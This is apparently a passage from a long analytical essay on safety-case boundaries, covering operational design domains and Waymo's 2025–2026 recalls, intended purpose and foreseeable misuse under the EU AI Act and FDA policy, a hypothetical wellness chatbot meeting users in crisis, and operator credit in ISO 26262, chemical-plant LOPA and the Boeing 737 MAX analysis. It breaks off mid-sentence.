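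The company still has a duty to state what it has left outside the boundary and who is responsible for it. Selbst and colleagues want developers to communicate the boundaries of a fairness guarantee, and developers should do the same for a safety claim. The company could replace the label "environment" for the ward with a statement that timely treatment depends on a nurse answering each alert within 15 minutes, that the company has not tested whether this happens, and that the ward manager has agreed to be responsible for it. Without such a statement, staffing can be missing from both the company's safety case and the hospital's, much as the handoff between regions was missing from the European airspace argument. This can happen even where rules divide clinical safety duties between makers and hospitals.

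Asking for the ward manager's agreement also lets her refuse. If she has one nurse for 14 patients at night, she can tell the company that nobody will answer an alert within 15 minutes. Then either the company would have to redesign the alert, or the hospital would have to pay for another nurse or do without the tool at night.

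## Limiting where and when an automated vehicle may operate

Self-driving car engineers have a formal counterpart to the hospital robot's "dry floors only", called the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". The definition comes from J3016, a classification of driving automation from the engineering association SAE International. An ODD can limit weather, place and time of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent.

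Unlike the hospital robot, a car can check some of these limits as it drives.

### How engineers write an ODD

Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One is a feature that drives only on freeways with fully controlled access, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. The other is a vehicle that drives only within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, gives the contrasting examples of a shuttle on fixed city routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a system for dry, four-lane divided motorways.

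Engineers can write fuller descriptions with ISO 34503, an international standard that provides a hierarchy of operating conditions and a format for writing them down. The conditions include static and dynamic attributes, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a summary of the standard's scope. The standard is mainly for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over within their ODD. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.

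An invented robotaxi might have the following ODD.

| Attribute | Limit | Hazard it excludes | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped city streets with limits up to 40 mph | Collisions at freeway speed | A route planner that uses only those streets |
| Weather | No snow | Skids on ice, hidden lane markings | A way to detect snow, and a safe place to stop |
| Light | Sunrise to sunset | Pedestrians the cameras miss in the dark | A clock, and trips that end before sunset |
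| Traffic | No streets closed for works or events | Workers and crowds in the road | Current closure notices, and recognition of cones |
| Connectivity | A working data link | A stuck car that cannot reach remote staff | A link monitor, and a safe response when the link drops |

Excluding snow from a car's operational design domain (ODD) removes ice from the safety argument, but it keeps the car off ice only if the car can detect snow and stop safely when it does. Checking the forecast before sending the car out helps, but the car may still meet snow later in the day. The limit also doesn't cover all ice. A wet street can freeze on a clear night, and a car could skid on it the next morning without leaving its ODD.

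### Hazards inside a broad category

Suppose the ODD also permits light rain, up to 2.5 millimetres an hour. This covers drizzle under a grey sky and drizzle with a low sun, when glare off the wet road can hide the lane markings. A rain sensor gives the same reading for both.

The makers test the car for 500 hours in light rain, and this kind of glare is present for 1% of that time, or 5 hours. If the car loses its lane on average once in every 20 hours of glare, they have about a 78% chance of seeing no failures. A fleet that later drives 100,000 hours in light rain would spend 1,000 hours in glare and lose its lane about 50 times. Better detection of the ODD's edge would not help, because the car is well inside the ODD when it fails.

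The makers could split the category and exclude light rain with a low sun. But an ODD with many combinations of conditions is harder for a car to check. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a vehicle that may drive through fog only in daytime, below 60 mph and with at least 10 metres' visibility. The machine could instead use a simpler and stricter limit. A drone that can cope with winds of 15 km/h and gusts of 20 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its maximum.

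### Arguing that the vehicle is safe outside its domain

The top claim in SACE, one of the methods in York's BIG argument, is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. A safety case must then support one claim about operation inside the operational design domain (ODD) and another about operation outside it. The second claim covers the risk that a safety case normally leaves out when it excludes conditions from the ODD.

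In Stage 7 of SACE, developers first describe the environment beyond the ODD and work out which excursions into it would be hazardous, using STPA or a similar method. For example, severe weather might blow a drone out to sea, where it loses contact with its base and landing may be unsafe. Hawkins and colleagues concede that developers can analyse only the conditions they can imagine.

The vehicle also has to detect the edge, often by indirect means. A car with a rainfall limit might use its windscreen wiper sensor and treat the switch to rapid wiping as the edge. This is acceptable if the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit. Detection is harder for a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, because rain can turn to sleet and then snow with no clear moment of change. Developers must consider whether the vehicle could detect the edge too early, too late, by mistake or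 not at all, and whether it could stop registering too soon that it had crossed. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so SACE also suggests simulation and analysis.

SACE sorts transitions using four states, defined by whether the vehicle is inside its domain and whether it is driving itself.

| Transition | SACE's assessment |
|---|---|
| Leaves the domain while still driving itself | Increased risk, perhaps only for a short time |
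| Returns to the domain while still driving itself | Should be safe |
| Hands over control as it leaves | Should be safe if the handover succeeds in time |
| Starts driving itself when already outside | Should never happen |

The condition in the third row is hard to meet, because drivers have taken around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an autonomous car.

Finally, developers choose a minimum-risk strategy for what the vehicle will do once it is outside its operating limits, and produce evidence that it will follow that strategy. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise, but a car in extreme weather cannot change the weather, so it needs another way to reduce the risk. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers decide whether this risk is acceptable, while passengers and other road users bear it. They want the engineers to record and communicate the basis for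 that decision.

SACE has two limits that matter for robotaxis. It covers only work done before deployment, and it deals with one vehicle at a time, without explicitly considering several that work together.

### How often a car leaves its domain unnoticed

Suppose the invented robotaxi leaves its ODD twice in every 1,000 hours of driving and fails to detect 5% of these exits. The rate of undetected exits is

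2/1,000 × 0.05 = 1/10,000

or one in every 10,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have one every day.

The car can also detect an exit and respond badly. In 10,000 hours it detects 19 of its 20 exits. If it fails to reach a safe state after 10% of those, that adds 1.9 unhandled exits to the one it didn't detect, for a total of 2.9. Halving the share of undetected exits would reduce the total to 2.45, while halving the share of bad responses would reduce it to 1.95. On these numbers, the makers should work on the response first.

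Narrowing the ODD can increase the number of exits. If the makers exclude all rain, the car leaves its ODD every time a shower starts during a trip. If exits rise from 2 to 20 per 1,000 hours and 5% still go undetected, there is one undetected exit per 1,000 hours. Most of these would be harmless, because drizzle is less dangerous than a flood. But the makers would no longer need evidence about how the car drives in rain, even though it would still sometimes drive in it.

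### A warning in the manual or a lock in the software

The 5% figure assumes that the car checks whether it is inside its ODD. Driver-assistance features, which steer and brake while a person supervises, don't have to make this check. Suppose two carmakers each sell a feature meant only for motorways. The first states this limit in the owner's manual, but the feature will start on any road with visible lane markings. The second compares the car's position with a map and blocks the feature on other roads.

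If each carmaker's customers try to use the feature for a million hours in total, 5% of them on roads outside its domain, the first carmaker's feature operates on those roads for 50,000 hours. If the second carmaker's map is wrong for 1% of those 50,000 hours, its feature operates there for 500. SACE is for systems that drive themselves, but the comparison is still useful because the first carmaker routinely allows something SACE treats as an error, which is a system starting up when it is already outside its domain.

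The first carmaker could reply that the driver can see what kind of road she is on and remains in charge. The standard classification also treats her as in charge. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* bases the levels of automation on the role that the design expects each party to play, which may differ from what they actually do. A feature therefore keeps its level even if drivers ignore the manual, so a reviewer cannot infer from the level whether they follow it. The map lock also has gaps, because it enforces the type of road but does nothing about roadworks, glare or ice.

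### Floods and closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns its cars and needs at most a day to change where all of them drive. Its recalls in 2025 and 2026 show how much this control achieves.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to an impassable flood on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but carried on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

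On the same day, Waymo narrowed the "approved scope of operation" of all 3,791 affected vehicles. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. These restrictions reduced the number of floods the cars would meet, but Waymo reported no change to what a car does when it meets one. A sudden flood on a road outside the restricted areas could produce the same result. NHTSA noted that the remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. The April restrictions may not have been enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

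Waymo had more trouble with freeway construction. The spring events below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn incidents come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and the dates of the November restrictions come from *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the same recalls in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

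| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway works in Phoenix, in six events | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into lanes with active construction near San Francisco | Restricted freeway driving, updated the software from 16 June and began to resume on 25 June |
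| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes in eight incidents | Narrowed the scope of operation on 6 November |
| 9 November | Entered closed lanes in three more incidents | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, then stopped freeway trips across the US |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, but on 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News quotes the DMV as saying the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action.

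A rule against entering closed lanes is difficult to enforce because the car has to recognise the closure, and failing to recognise closures was part of the original problem. Waymo can use a map to enforce a rule against driving on freeways, but this broader rule rules out many safe trips to prevent a few dangerous ones. It also moves some journeys onto surface streets, where cars encounter more pedestrians and cyclists, and that risk needs to be counted too.

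### Hazards an ODD does not remove

School buses use the same ordinary streets as robotaxis. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what others would do. The software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

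Waymo updated its software and left the ODD unchanged. The update may not have worked. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether it was adequate, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. It could instead have restricted the ODD to keep its cars off school routes at the start and end of the school day, but that would not have made them better at stopping for school buses elsewhere.

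Another recall concerned police officers directing traffic. Tiền Phong describes a Waymo that stopped correctly at an officer's signal in May 2026. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car did not retain the instruction to stop. Once the junction ahead looked clear, it drove off and hit another vehicle. SACE warns of a similar error, in which a vehicle crosses the edge of the ODD and discards that information too soon.

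During the San Francisco fireworks of 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos became stranded in heavy traffic around the Presidio park, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays a report that other Waymos waited in line behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, with a long queue of ordinary cars behind them. Elsewhere in the city, at least two Waymos drove through lit fireworks, and one, which was empty, caught fire. Nobody was hurt.

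Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion". Its rival Uber blamed Waymo for several obstructions in a letter, but Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, points out that more people than expected had come to the city, many by car. The congestion would have been bad even without robotaxis.

Stopping may be the safest response for one car in conditions it cannot handle, but dozens of cars stopped in the same few streets can block an ambulance. The calculation of undetected exits does not account for this because it counts each exit separately, and developers could overlook it too because SACE focuses on a single vehicle. Something similar happened during a power cut the previous December, when the traffic lights went dark and, according to SFist, Waymos stopped because they could not reach remote staff.

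California's 2026 rules now let local emergency officials declare a temporary restricted zone during an emergency, Sierra Daily News reports. Driverless cars may not enter the zone, and those already inside must leave. This assigns responsibility for the hazard to officials who may know about it before the cars detect it. But a car that is stuck in traffic or out of power cannot leave.

### Starting with a small domain

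An ODD lets a company put cars on the road before they can drive everywhere. If the company had to show that its cars were safe in snow before it could carry passengers in Los Angeles, it would spend years on a hazard its customers rarely meet. The University of York applies the same principle in its earlier guidance, where it advises that a developer may need to restrict a vehicle's defined operating conditions further if the evidence does not show that the vehicle is safe enough within them.

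California sets these limits through its permits. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) explained in a letter of August 2026 that a manufacturer must identify its ODD when it applies to the DMV, which issues a permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Before 21 November 2025, Waymo's permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in Southern California, mainly the city of Los Angeles. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, the DMV then added the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asked the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger ODD.

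Crash records partly support this approach. L.A. Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes an analysis of federal data showing that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. A crash rate for the whole fleet is more informative than a claim about the ODD alone, because it includes crashes that happen after a car has left its ODD. It is less useful for rare events. A car might drive into a construction crew so seldom that the average would barely change, and the rate would not show whether cars can recognise the crew's cones.

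Waymo opened freeways, one of its later stages, to passengers in 2025, citing its experience, its testing and its work with safety officials, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported. It had to withdraw from them twice in 2026. The ODD let Waymo withdraw from freeways while still serving city streets, and it did so before anyone was hurt in a closed lane. But Waymo had opened freeways to passengers, and reopened them in June, before its cars could reliably recognise a closed lane. The DMV will now consider lifting the ban only when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Under SACE, developers should provide such evidence before they deploy a vehicle.

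## Limiting the uses a product is assessed for

An operational design domain (ODD) limits the conditions a vehicle drives in, and sensors can detect some of those conditions. A statement of intended purpose limits what people do with a product to the use the supplier says it is meant for. This limit is harder to monitor, because people find uses the supplier did not intend.

Because the hospital robot's purpose is to deliver supplies, its makers have no reason to consider what could happen to a passenger. But suppose a porter rides on the back of the robot. A visitor walks out of a side room, and the robot brakes as hard as it can to avoid a collision, the main hazard of its intended use. The visitor is unharmed, but the braking makes the porter fall over the load and break a wrist.

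Product safety rules limit how far makers can exclude unintended uses from an assessment. Makers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use the supplier did not intend but can expect from ordinary human behaviour.

### Misuse of machines and medical devices

ISO 12100, the general international standard for machinery safety, and ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, define foreseeable misuse in almost the same way, as use that the maker did not intend but that could result from readily predictable human behaviour. A use can meet this definition even if the manual forbids it. For example, if the robot has a flat platform at knee height and moves at walking pace, some porters will ride it. Similarly, the maker of an insulin pump should expect some patients to wear it in the shower.

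The standards also rank the remedies. Makers should design the hazard out if they can, add protective measures if they can't, and rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. The robot's makers could fit a sloping cover that nobody can stand on. Failing that, they could add a weight sensor that stops the robot from moving with a person aboard. A "no riding" sticker comes last because it works only if porters obey it.

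The makers do not have to anticipate everything. Probably no one could readily predict that a patient would take the robot apart to build a go-kart, and deliberate attacks raise separate questions.

### How the AI Act treats misuse

The European Union's AI Act uses the same pair of ideas. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider is the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. Evidence of the intended purpose includes sales materials and statements as well as instructions and technical documents, so an advertisement can widen the purpose that the manual describes.

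Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose which may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The reference to other systems goes beyond the ISO definitions. It could cover another company's AI agent sending a product requests that the product's makers never planned for.

The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, they must identify and analyse the risks of intended use, then estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must also adopt measures to address risks, but this requirement refers only to the risks of intended use. Read literally, the text would let a provider evaluate a foreseeable misuse and do nothing about it.

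Other parts of the Act count against that reading. Article 9 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks they have identified and evaluated, as far as technically feasible, and it makes no exception for risks from misuse. Under Recital 65, in the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should mitigate risks in light of both intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. A provider who relied on the literal reading would be taking a legal risk.

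Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. For the sepsis alert, that would exclude risks from night-shift nurse numbers but include the failure to display the age of each reading. Article 9 also requires tests to show that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose, but it doesn't require equivalent tests for misuse. A provider might therefore run thousands of tests of the intended use and assess misuse only on paper.

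### What applies now and what moved

Providers do not yet have to comply with Article 9, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The dates below come from the regulation and from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definitions in Article 3; the original bans, such as the one on manipulative techniques | 2 February 2025 |
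| Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans concerning non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 9, for systems with a listed high-risk use, such as recruitment or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 9, for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

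Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one of the official standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had come out. Providers do not yet have an officially recognised method for assessing misuse.

Article 9 will not apply to some products even after these dates. A high-risk system already on the market is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus also moved machinery into a part of the Act where Article 9 does not directly apply. If the hospital robot counts as machinery, the law on machinery would have to cover the porter.

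### A wellness companion in a crisis

Suppose a company sells a chatbot as a "wellness companion, not medical advice". Its intended purpose is to help healthy adults sleep better and manage everyday stress. One night, a user writes that she doesn't want to be alive. The company's hazard analysis covers bad sleep tips but not suicide, because a crisis is outside the intended purpose.

The company's marketing helps show whether it should have expected this. The company advertises "someone to talk to when nobody else is awake", which a person who feels desperate at night could easily take as an invitation. If it also advertised help with depression, the conversation might not count as misuse, because under the Act sales materials help to define the intended purpose.

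The design also makes the conversation foreseeable. The chatbot has an open text box, remembers what users told it last week and replies warmly to almost anything, so users are far more likely to confide in it than in a sleep diary with five buttons.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also warned about this hazard. It held an advisory committee meeting on generative AI for mental health in November 2025. The FDA named failure to detect suicidal thoughts and unhealthy attachment to the AI among the hazards, according to the National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026). A company that launched a similar product after that meeting could hardly claim that the hazard was unforeseen.

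The same article cites a 2023 survey in which about 42% of American high school students reported persistent sadness or hopelessness. This suggests that many potential users are struggling, but it doesn't show how many of them talk to a chatbot about it, or how often this product's users go beyond its stated purpose. The company can find that out by reading its users' conversations. If 0.2% of users write about suicide in a given week, reading that week's conversations from 1,500 randomly chosen users would give the company about a 95% chance of finding at least one user who did.

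If the chatbot has 500,000 weekly users, 0.2% of them is 1,000 people. Suppose it recognises 90% of these people and shows them a crisis line. The company could add a prominent disclaimer, which we generously assume stops 30% of them from raising the subject, or improve recognition to 99%.

| What the company does | People who write about suicide each week | People the chatbot fails to recognise |
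|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 100 |
| Adds the disclaimer | 700 | 70 |
| Improves recognition | 1,000 | 10 |
| Both | 700 | 7 |

Even the drop from 100 to 70 overstates the disclaimer's benefit, because the 300 people who stay silent are still in danger. Some may ring a helpline or wake a friend, and others may talk to nobody. If the chatbot would have recognised 270 of the 300 and shown them a crisis line, the disclaimer might leave some of them worse off.

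Better recognition also has a drawback. If the chatbot wrongly flags 1% of the other 499,000 users, almost 5,000 people see a crisis line they didn't need. Showing them a phone number does little harm, but the harm would be large if the company called an ambulance each time, or if the chatbot refused to talk to anyone who sounded sad.

A disclaimer is still worth having because it can correct a user who thinks a clinician is reading her messages. European law has also required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since August 2026. But Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's commentary on that duty, points out that such a label does not show people whether the content is true or what to do if it is wrong. The user at three in the morning needs to know where to get help.

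### The FDA on wellness products and intended use

The companion's American supplier would probably hope to rely on the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a policy for products that promote a healthy lifestyle. To qualify, a product must be intended only for general wellness and present a low risk to the safety of users and other people. A "not medical advice" disclaimer is relevant to the intended use but doesn't show that the risk is low. A supplier who knows that people consult the chatbot in a crisis would have trouble arguing that a bad answer is low-risk.

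The disclaimer may not establish the intended use. According to legal advice in the National Law Review, a wellness product's intended use can depend on how the company describes, displays and updates it, so companies should review advertisements, screens, notifications and support material together. A single notification that reads "Feeling hopeless? Let's talk" could establish an intended use that the label disclaims.

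Generative AI's open-ended inputs and variable outputs can make it harder to confine a product's intended use, as the FDA acknowledged in an August 2026 discussion paper, reported in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. A long conversation can also move from giving information to directing what someone does. A user might ask why she sleeps badly and, twenty messages later, receive advice to stop taking her antidepressants. A reviewer who tested one question at a time would miss this shift.

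The FDA is also considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes information for patients any less directive, but has not decided. Its paper sets no requirements. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the FDA expects to keep its existing approach, which considers intended use and technology, with formal guidance to follow. The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* describes one idea in the paper, which is to test whether a device recognises urgent situations and stays within its stated purpose. Such tests would provide evidence of what the chatbot does, reducing reliance on the supplier's wording.

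Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental-health condition among them. Moen writes for an app company with an interest in the subject, but anyone can check the count against the public list. If the count is right, a supplier who wants to sell a chatbot like this in the United States currently has a strong reason to call it a wellness product.

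### Whether terms of use can keep a system out of the high-risk class

In the EU, a system's intended purpose helps determine whether Article 9 applies. The AI Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, education, credit and policing. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that a system whose intended purpose matches none of the listed uses is not high-risk under that list. The wellness companion does not obviously match any of them. It could still be high-risk as a medical device that needs outside assessment, but it is labelled as having no medical purpose.

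The duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse is meant to stop a supplier from ignoring a use by calling it unintended. But this duty, set out in Article 9, applies only to systems already classified as high-risk, and classification depends largely on the use the supplier intends. If the companion's supplier keeps it outside the high-risk class, Article 9 does not oblige the supplier to consider the user in crisis.

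The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the banned use. The guidelines say providers should state any limits clearly, concretely and coherently across all their materials.

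Take a general office assistant whose terms forbid customers to rank job applicants with it:

- If the website shows a smiling recruiter sorting CVs with the assistant, the ban will not keep it out of the high-risk class.
- If the terms, advertisements, examples and documentation all exclude recruitment, the ban probably will, even if a few customers ignore it.
- If they all exclude recruitment but a third of customers use it for that anyway, the answer is less clear.

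The draft's general principles focus on how the provider presents the system, and they set no level of actual use at which a consistent exclusion stops counting. They also don't require the assistant to refuse a request to rank CVs, though a refusal would at least show that the provider meant the exclusion. A customer who changes the system's purpose may take on the provider's duties. CEE Legal Matters illustrates this with an employee who uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs despite a hypothetical ban.

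Providers make this classification themselves, under the supervision of national authorities. The guidelines will not bind anyone even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft closed in July 2026, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500.

### Products with no single purpose

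Suppliers of general-purpose AI can reasonably object that they can't assess every use separately. If an assistant can help with 50 kinds of task, for 20 kinds of user, in 10 kinds of setting, there are 10,000 combinations to assess. An analyst who spent one working day on each would need about 40 years, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

Industry groups also worry about excessive caution. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, and asks the FDA not to treat software as a device if it does not meet the legal definition. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, who would benefit from a narrower reading of that definition, but delayed access is a real harm. A supplier might withdraw a chatbot that helps thousands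 of people sleep if it had to analyse every possible conversation.

Regulators have to consider how people actually use a product. A court considering a death would have the user's conversation with the product as evidence, as well as the supplier's description of it as a "wellness companion". In hindsight, almost any misuse looks predictable, so suppliers can protect themselves by recording which uses they considered, what they knew at the time and why they ruled some out.

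The European Union regulates one kind of harm even when causing it is not an AI system's purpose. From 2 December 2026, providers may not supply AI systems whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get them without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards may include usage restrictions, but together they must demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A clause in the terms of use is unlikely to do that alone.

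Under the same regulation, whether AI counts as a safety component of a product depends on more than its purpose. AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not normally count, but it does if its failure would endanger health and safety. A lift company could not avoid this classification by describing its AI speed controller as an energy saver if a fault in the controller could injure passengers.

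Both rules work because legislators could name the harm in advance. Suppliers of general-purpose systems can similarly list the most serious harms, sample real conversations to see which uses occur, and analyse the combinations that are common or dangerous. This might reduce the 10,000 combinations to a few dozen.

A supplier that looks for problems will find some and can then no longer claim ignorance, so it is tempted not to look. Article 9 reduces this temptation by requiring providers of high-risk systems to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring data after launch. The companion's supplier has no such duty under Article 9 if it stays outside the high-risk class. It may have privacy reasons for leaving conversations unread. But if it already studies them to learn what keeps people subscribed, it could also count how many of those people are in crisis.

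## Counting on operators and users to prevent harm

A supplier may foresee a dangerous situation but expect someone to step in before it causes harm. The hospital robot's makers, for example, count on a nurse to press the stop button in time. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second on a wet floor towards a patient 3 metres away. It needs about 57 centimetres to stop, so the nurse has 1.6 seconds to notice the danger, reach the button and press it. If the makers assume that she always will, they leave the collision out of their risk estimate.

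Engineers often express the assumption that operators or users will prevent harm as a class or a probability. People prevent many accidents, so giving them no credit would be wrong. But the class or probability chosen can determine whether anyone has to make the product safer.

### How a driver's reactions lower a safety requirement

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, rates each hazardous event in three ways. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often a car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how well people can avoid the harm. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's definition, which attributes avoiding the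 harm to the "timely reactions of the driver".

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the simple rule of adding the three numbers. The table applies this rule to a fault with the highest severity and exposure, using the class names in Automotive IQ's *Car safety*.

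| Controllability | Sum with S3 and E4 | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable | 10 | ASIL D |
| C2: normally controllable | 9 | ASIL C |
| C1: simply controllable | 8 | ASIL B |
| C0: controllable in general | Does not apply | No ASIL |

The last step skips ASIL A because, under the rule, an event with a zero rating gets no level. An engineer who moves a fault from C1 to C0 removes the requirement, even though the fault is as likely as before and can still kill someone if the driver doesn't react.

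A fault's controllability class depends on estimates of what drivers can do. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, C2 means that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm, and engineers have to make many assumptions even with the standard's guidance. Suppose a fault pulls the steering towards the next lane on a motorway. If 92% of drivers would correct it in time, the fault is C2. The carmaker then adds a feature that keeps the car in its lane, and some drivers start looking at their phones. If only 85% would now correct the fault in time, it becomes C3, and the same steering motor has to meet ASIL D.

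Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, treated driver inattention as possible foreseeable misuse, particularly when the car steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. They also found that the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) for some hazards can change with the level of automation. If the car drives itself, the person inside may be blind or have never learned to drive, so engineers generally have to assume that the hazard would be difficult or impossible to control (class C3).

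Shinde and colleagues want to extend controllability for such cars to cover the vehicle's ability to fall back to a safe state and how predictable its behaviour is to others. Including predictability would still mean relying partly on people to prevent harm, but now on the pedestrians and drivers around the car, who never agreed to supervise it.

### Operator credit in a chemical plant

Chemical companies use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. Analysts estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails.

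Suppose the cooling on a reactor fails 0.1 times per year, or once in ten years. A relief valve should release the pressure but fails 1 time in 100. The reactor would then burst 0.001 times per year, or once in 1,000 years. The company's target is once in 10,000 years, so it needs another safeguard. It could install an automatic shut-off. It could also give credit to an operator who hears a temperature alarm and closes the feed by hand. If he fails 1 time in 10, the sum is

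0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year

and the plant meets its target without any new equipment. If he actually fails half the time, the result is 0.0005, five times too high.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of the cause and of each other. Suppose a faulty temperature sensor causes half of the cooling failures, and the same sensor feeds the operator's alarm. The operator then hears no alarm in half of the emergencies. If he fails 1 time in 10 when the alarm sounds, he fails 55% of the time overall. Training him to respond perfectly would only reduce this to 50%, while a separate sensor for the alarm would reduce it to 10%.

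### The pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX analysis

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when a fault and a person's response to it depend on the same sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations and examined how Boeing had assessed the risk. Unless another source is cited, the account below follows the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

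The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted during manual flight with the flaps retracted, if either of two sensors measured too high an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high. A single faulty sensor could therefore cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

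Boeing knew that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and analysed this hazard using four assumptions about the pilots:

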